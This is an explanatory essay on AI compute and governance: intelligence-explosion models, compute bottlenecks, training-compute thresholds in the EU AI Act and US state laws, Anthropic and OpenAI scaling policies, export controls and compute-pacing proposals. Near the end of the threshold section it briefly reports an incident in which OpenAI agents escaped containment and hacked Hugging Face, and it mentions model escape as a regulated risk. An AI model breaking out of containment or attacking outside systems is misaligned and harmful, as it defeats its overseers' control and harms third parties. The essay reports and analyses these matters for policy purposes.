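All these estimates come from periods when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers use compute to test ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Without new chips, adding a huge number of automated researchers might leave most of them waiting to test their ideas.

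Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run experiments at that scale. This helps less if the informative experiments also get larger, since researchers may learn little about a far larger model from a test on a GPT-3-sized one. But Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run and stop a run as soon as its result was clear. They could also work more on prompting and on the software around a model, which needs little compute.

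More speculatively, Eth and Davidson suggest that AI research could move away from machine learning and back towards designing systems by hand. This would reverse the trend behind Sutton's bitter lesson. They argue that general methods may have won because computing power grew much faster than the number of researchers. If the stock of chips were fixed while the automated workforce grew rapidly, methods that need a lot of intellectual labour might become competitive again.

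How much these workarounds could achieve depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits total research effort. If labour and compute start out equally important and labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, research effort would rise about 35-fold with an elasticity of 2.58, tenfold with an elasticity of 1 and only twofold with an elasticity of 0.5.

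Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in wages and chip rental prices with changes in the amount of compute per employee, and got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

| Input that labour might replace | Elasticity | Standard error | Implication |
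|---|---|---|---|
| All research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour easily replaces compute |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour cannot replace experiments |

Their model rules out a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages as models grew. Companies shifted their spending towards compute in both versions, which suggests that compute can replace labour if it was getting cheaper, but that companies could not do without experiments if those were getting more expensive.

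Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, by enough that progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. They consider this fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, the condition is the same as Eth and Davidson's: r must be above 1.

The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant throughout the data, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The idea behind that estimate is still plausible, because many improvements that work in small models fail in large ones.

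### Improvements that need larger training runs

In his post for Epoch AI, Ho describes a bottleneck that would remain even if researchers chose their experiments perfectly. If most past gains came from innovations that become more valuable with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then some of the progress credited to researchers came from larger training runs. Models that attribute all of that progress to research effort, or to effort and experiments, would then overstate r. On a fixed stock of chips, developers could not keep enlarging their training runs, so the gains that depend on larger runs would stop growing.

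Some innovations become useful only in large models. Ho thinks that training a small model like GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, but the same method became important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. An automated researcher with only small machines might come up with such an idea and wrongly discard it.

Ho sees ways around this bottleneck. Researchers might find methods that greatly improve performance without larger runs, though he asks why nobody has found them if they are easy to find. Better data and practice tasks may depend less on scale, so AI systems could perhaps keep improving by building better tasks for their successors. He thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent an explosion, but he gives about a 15% chance that software will progress by five orders of magnitude in a year.

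### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Eth and Davidson measure smarter AI and more numerous AI on one scale. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research work that a unit of compute can do on those tasks. The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of compute fixed, and it counts only the inference compute that runs the automated researchers.

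If efficiency improves but capability does not, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. When AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by no more than:

1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, is 0.61 (Tadepalli's baseline), the ceiling is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If capability improves without efficiency, the ceiling rises, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. So an explosion requires capability and efficiency to both improve fast enough, and fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

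Each therefore has its own version of r. The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. Both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates them from recent growth rates, expressed as natural logarithms per year:

efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

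The 0.92 is a weighted average and means that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Half the weight goes to how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score on difficult science questions is falling for openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally between estimates for image recognition, language model training and the innovations that Gundlach's team found to help equally at every scale. The 0.86 in both formulas means that staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year.

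The capability calculation uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 per year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and counts only that share, because a fixed stock of chips would not allow larger training runs. The figure of 1.31 describes how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths, and implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do.

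Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
| Only efficiency does | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 95% interval for returns is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Its growth rate is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

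The 49% is a share of simulations, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Small choices can move the efficiency returns across the threshold. Leaving out the low figure from Gundlach's team raises them from 1.07 to about 1.26. Counting experimental compute as a research input, which Tadepalli treats as the upper end of the range for research growth, lowers them to 0.80. The capability returns look less likely to cross the threshold, but the figure for task lengths comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability returns to about 1.4.

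The model leaves out limits on experimental compute, which could prevent an explosion that the calculation allows. It also assumes that some research always requires people, and it treats superhuman skill at choosing research directions merely as greater efficiency. These two assumptions could make an explosion look less likely than it is. The finding that efficiency is probably the tighter constraint is more useful than the 49% estimate because it identifies the quantity most worth measuring.

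### Other models and a compute slowdown

Other models use different inputs. Davidson and Houlden consider the initial speed-up from automating research, the penalty for parallel work, the distance to the limits of software and the value of r. Epoch's GATE covers the whole economy. Its inputs include the cost of expanding chip production, the effective compute needed to automate tasks and how easily tasks substitute for one another. It then calculates how much investors would spend. Because the stock of chips can grow in GATE, it is less suited to studying software alone. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, uses projections of human labour and of compute for training, experiments and automated coding. It also gives a large role to research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

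Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, which rules out a software explosion. In the long run, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. Time horizons have grown steadily alongside compute, so halving compute growth would also halve the growth of time horizons. Adding human researchers to the model doesn't change this result if hiring slows along with compute.

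They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years instead of four, because that milestone was further away to begin with and more of the progress towards it would happen after growth had slowed.

This forecast and the explosion scenario differ mainly in whether automated labour can replace experiments. If it can, time horizons could keep growing after compute growth slows, or grow faster. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast would hold only until a software explosion began.

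### Evidence from 2026

AI already helps with AI research, but this feedback loop can speed up progress without being strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch's capability index to estimate how strong it would have to be. If r is 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after Claude models had gained 16 points on the index. That is about 9% per point, and the self-reported fourfold gain is probably too high. Reaching the 15% threshold over those 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

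The 9% is an average over the period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. But a METR experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun found steeply diminishing returns to spending on AI agents. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while spending on human labour continued to bring gains.

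AI is also getting better at deciding what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at such decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They say one of the biggest gaps in the public data is the lack of direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

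Better research decisions do not show that r is above 1, because a large new supply of AI labour would speed up research at first even if the gains later faded. While compute keeps growing, it is also hard to tell how much of the progress comes from AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could accelerate in areas where answers are easy to check, including optimizing algorithms, without improving as quickly at most other work.

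Results on benchmarks of AI research are mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but the models solve few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra that found weaknesses in research taste and execution. Benchmark problems also differ from the real work of training a language model, so even high scores would be indirect evidence.

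In a METR study published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could build its successor even if r were below 1 and each further improvement took longer than the last.

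## Training-compute thresholds in law and company policy

Governments have used training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. A training-compute threshold is the amount above which a law or company policy imposes duties. President Biden set the first national threshold, 10^26 FLOP, in an executive order of October 2023. The European Union and three American states have since written thresholds into law.

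### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. The developer has to choose the number of parameters and training tokens in advance, and the 6ND rule estimates compute as six times the product of those two numbers.

Compute is also hard to misstate, because outsiders can compare the reported figure with the number of chips a company bought or rented and how long it ran them. Training cost rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts universities and most small companies without anyone having to list them. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million H100 chip-hours, which comes to about $16 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much.

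Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a detailed case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute was the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm, but that regulators should use it only as a first filter. They proposed that developers whose models cross a threshold be required to notify the government and test those models, and that the test results determine which safeguards each model needs. They also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

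False alarms are acceptable when a compute threshold is used as a first filter, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork. It is a bigger problem if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, since nobody is then required to test it.

### The rules and their status

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
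| US executive order | 10^26 FLOP | Report training, security measures and safety tests to the Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
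| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports | Enacted |

The executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. No model on the market had reached the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds no strong technical basis for the 10^26 figure. President Trump revoked the order a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch puts above 10^26 FLOP.

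The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of them unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

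In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to apply these rules. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), they treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it generates text, images or video. Developers should estimate the total compute before a large training run, to within about 30%. They must include fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which a count of the final run would miss. A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

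California's SB 53 also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Any developer of a model above that threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

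New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. For a model to be covered, the original RAISE Act also required its training compute to have cost at least $100 million. The act also covered models distilled from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and copied California's definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as having the same main elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

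Legislators knew that a fixed number would go out of date. SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update its definition of a covered model every year, according to the California Legislature's text. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine which developers counted as large. The final version of SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, so only the legislature can change the threshold. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, and the act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

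### Effective compute in company policies

AI companies tried to account for better algorithms by using effective compute in their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, three months later, required them after every twofold increase or major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind chose a sixfold increase in 2024.

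These rules implied frequent testing. If effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, as the figures from Bengio and colleagues suggest, it quadruples in five to seven months and doubles in about three. But a company first has to calculate its effective compute, and the result depends on the scale and the older method it chooses for comparison. Post-training can also add new abilities with little extra compute.

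In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger and added another for six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. In February 2026 the company switched to publishing risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in April 2025. It now tests each new frontier model it plans to release, as well as updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and compares the results with capability levels it calls "High" and "Critical".

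Anthropic's policy also used effective compute as a measure of danger. By 2025 one of its capability thresholds covered AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It set the threshold at two years of such progress in a single year, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

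If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t after t years. The time until 10^25 is enough is therefore 1 ÷ log10(g):

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 10^23 |

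Three years passed between Biden's order and autumn 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a model that would have just reached the order's threshold in 2023 could by then be matched with less compute than even the EU's threshold. The thresholds may erode faster than that, because the relevant rate is that of catch-up progress. At the median rate in Scher's analysis for MIRI, 16-fold a year, compute needs fall by a factor of ten in ten months. Some of that speed comes from distillation, but a regulator worried about dangerous models would have to count distilled ones too.

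Growing budgets have the opposite effect, pushing more models over the threshold. Rijo reports that by June 2025 Epoch had counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Epoch projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Lawmakers have to keep raising the threshold if they want to cover only the few most advanced models, and keep lowering it if they want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. Much of the argument over the right number is about which of these goals the law should serve.

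### Hooker's and Ord's criticisms

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Setting a threshold in advance assumes that people can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and their record at this is poor. She suggested adjusting thresholds to the models being released and using an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

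Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Heim and Koessler's filter, which assumes only that models above the threshold are more likely to be dangerous than models below it. Nobody has to know what a model will be able to do at 10^26 FLOP. The assumption is plausible for models from the same year. It is much less reliable across years, or between companies whose methods differ greatly in efficiency, because developers with more efficient methods can train more capable models without crossing a fixed threshold.

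In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord objects that training-compute thresholds can miss capability gained from inference after training. He estimates that ten times more inference could make a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the American threshold, perform like one trained with 6 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Whoever runs the model decides how much inference to use, possibly long after a regulator has classified the model. Counting inference toward the threshold would not fix this, because a popular chatbot uses a huge amount of inference on easy questions. Testing a model with a generous inference budget would be more informative, but it would measure capability rather than compute.

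### The dispute of autumn 2026

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for regulation. In June 2026 it began recommending 10^25 for large developers' models. The number became a political issue in October, after Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically test the developers and their frontier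 models. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he thought it would cover too many others, eventually including most of Silicon Valley. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" On November 30 he added that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred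 times the proposed threshold.

Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Some used considerably less, and the models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone could therefore miss some highly capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believed its training was more efficient than theirs.

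According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment there that "most" doesn't rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. He had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 for the smaller Opus 4 models and lowered his estimate after the announcement.

Sacks and McCandlish could both be right about the numbers if a few of the largest models use around 10^27 FLOP and many other capable ones use less than a tenth of that. In that case, the largest runs are a poor guide to where the threshold should be. McCandlish's disclosure is good evidence that 10^26 is too high for a law meant to cover the most capable models. It is weaker evidence that the threshold should be 10^25, since Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model.

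Sacks's worry about startups is reasonable if compute is the only test. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million at the prices assumed above. If a dollar keeps buying 1.5 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before, the same run will cost less than $5 million in three years. A revenue test like California's would remove most of the problem, because a startup could cross the compute threshold without taking on the heaviest duties.

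McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left unregulated an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, state officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A lower compute threshold might not have changed that, because SB 53 also limits which incidents count as critical. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury.

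### Capability, spending and company size

The most direct alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least a year. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal testing centre define frontier models by the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update the definition regularly. Such a definition would not become less effective as algorithms improved. But developers could not be sure whether it covered a model until they had at least partly trained it, and a weak test could miss a dangerous ability.

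Pretraining loss is an intermediate measure between compute and capability. A scaling law links each level of loss to an amount of effective compute, so a limit on loss would still hold if better algorithms reached that level with fewer FLOP. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who called this "directionally much better than just compute".

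Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and co-founded Anthropic, responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out everything the model learns at that stage. They could also manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. A developer could presumably leave such a gap on purpose, which would raise the measured loss and do little harm to useful abilities. The three still think limits on loss would do some good alongside other measures.

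Spending thresholds are easy to understand and can explicitly exempt small developers, as New York's $100 million floor would have done. But the cost of reaching a given capability falls even faster than the compute required, because chips also get cheaper. A threshold based on the cost of one run therefore becomes outdated faster than one based on FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, judged compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, though best combined with others.

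A law can also apply to companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, with annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. That spending includes experiments, reinforcement learning and failed runs, so a company could not avoid the law by making its final run more efficient. The law would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

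A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines several of these tests. Its measures of scale include a valuation above $10 billion, annual AI research spending above $500 million, more than 500 AI employees and training runs above 10^26 FLOP. To be covered, a company would also have to control AI above a capability threshold that a new state commission would set, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

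Selecting companies by total research spending and then testing their models for dangerous abilities would keep the useful part of Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach, with a first filter that better algorithms could not so easily undermine. It would still miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a larger one. California's legislators foresaw this and included a finding in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also proposed independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power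 to cap AI systems' work on their own successors.

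## Controlling AI development through chips and data centres

Compute thresholds determine which developers have to report on their models and test them. Governments can also regulate the chips themselves, by counting them, deciding who gets them or limiting what they can do. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make a detailed case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, the other two inputs to AI development, because it depends on physical machines.

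Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and data centres can cover several football fields. A chip's owner can also keep other people from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but they have no comparable way to measure researchers' talent. Very few companies make the best chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

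Sastry and colleagues describe three ways to use this control:

- **Visibility** means knowing who has the chips. Manufacturers could give every AI chip a unique identifier, and each seller would report transfers to an international registry that auditors could check.
- **Allocation** means influencing who gets them. Governments could buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them gradually. Every six months, for example, this "compute reserve" might decide to fill only half of each order and keep the rest.
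- **Enforcement** means making some violations technically difficult. A chip could exchange data at full speed with a fixed group of other chips but only slowly with any outside it, so nobody could join thousands together for a large training run.

Sastry and colleagues call the enforcement ideas highly speculative and disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable. For instance, a registry could expose commercial secrets, and a reserve would give its operators great power over a whole industry.

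### The forecasting claim behind the argument

The physical properties of chips make it possible for governments to control compute, but this would give them control over AI only if compute drives capability. Sastry and colleagues therefore rely on the forecasters' claim that it does, and support it with Epoch's data on training runs, the scaling laws and Sutton's bitter lesson.

Some measures depend on stronger assumptions about compute than others. A chip registry is useful as long as the companies with the most compute tend to build the most capable models. A compute reserve can slow progress only if developers cannot easily make up for missing chips with better ideas or more researchers. A limit on connecting chips depends on an even stronger assumption, that nobody can train a dangerous model on the clusters that remain possible. The registry's assumption is well supported. The limit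 on connections could work for a while, but the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling.

Some researchers have also worked in both fields. Lennart Heim worked on the 2022 study of training compute that led to Epoch, and was at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford when he co-wrote the 2024 paper. His co-authors included several OpenAI employees and Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*. The paper cites Cotra's and Davidson's reports as examples of how officials could use compute to anticipate future AI. At MIRI, Aaron Scher has estimated algorithmic progress and co-written a proposal for an international limit on training compute.

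### American export controls

US limits on access to compute have mainly targeted China. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software needed to make them. It updated these rules a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have covered the parameters of some trained models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

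Controls on shipping chips to Chinese companies did not stop them from renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, extends the licence requirement to overseas data centres that supply these companies with a significant amount of computing power. It covers customers with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies can avoid this requirement by reporting their transactions.

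The rule sets its limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Running for 90 days at 35% utilisation, they would perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is six or seven times the training compute of GPT-3 but a fifth of the EU's threshold. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to train a modest model without triggering the requirement, but not one near the frontier.

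When Huawei released phones in 2023 with an advanced chip made in China, critics worried that the earlier controls were speeding up China's efforts to become independent of foreign suppliers. Others replied that China had been working towards this long before 2022.

The first reports on the new rule suggest that access to chips matters a great deal to Chinese developers. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. If effective compute at the frontier grows 10- to 30-fold a year, a nine-month lag would correspond to having 6 to 13 times less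 effective compute than the leading developers.

This evidence is thin, because the rule had been in force for only a week and both figures are expectations. American companies were also making it harder to distil their models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to both measures, and nobody has separated their effects. Even the pessimistic reports describe a delay of months, so the controls seem more likely to preserve a lead than to stop a determined competitor.

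### Limiting the compute spent on research

Export controls limit how many chips a developer can use. Some proposals from 2026 would instead limit what companies do with the chips they have. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project responded within days with *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which sets out several options that it describes as tentative.

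One option would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including training better models. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so they would gain little by using it to get ahead of competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project counted as safety research. The government would measure the models' abilities, perhaps with Epoch's capability index, and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow. Another option would let companies automate their research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

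Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out how companies could account for their compute. Both had also worked on the August proposals. Their method has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of work, the person or account responsible, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs by purpose. It also estimates how much capacity was idle.
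3. It publishes the share of compute spent on each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Suppose a company uses a million hours on H100s and 400,000 hours on a newer chip that counts as 2.5 H100s. Its total is two million H100-hours. If 1.3 million of them went to making models more capable, it would report a share of 65%.

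Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes running experiments, preparing training data, training models, and using AI models to help with any of these. They admit the line is hard to draw. In their example, a company with no limits uses 66% of its compute for such work, while one pacing its progress uses 20% for it and 51% for serving customers. They think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to mislead the auditors.

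Limiting capabilities research to a fixed percentage of a company's compute would mainly delay progress. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces the compute for capabilities research 3.3-fold. But if the company's total compute grows three- or fourfold a year, as spending on compute recently has at OpenAI and Anthropic, that compute returns to its old level in about a year and then keeps growing as fast as before. The 5% limit would delay it by about two years. To slow progress for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or also limit total compute, which makes the regular measurements of capability an important part of the August proposal.

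The delay would be shorter if automated researchers could make up for having fewer experiments.

### How capabilities spread

The main objection to controlling AI through chips is that better algorithms, cheaper hardware and distillation spread capabilities to developers with fewer chips.

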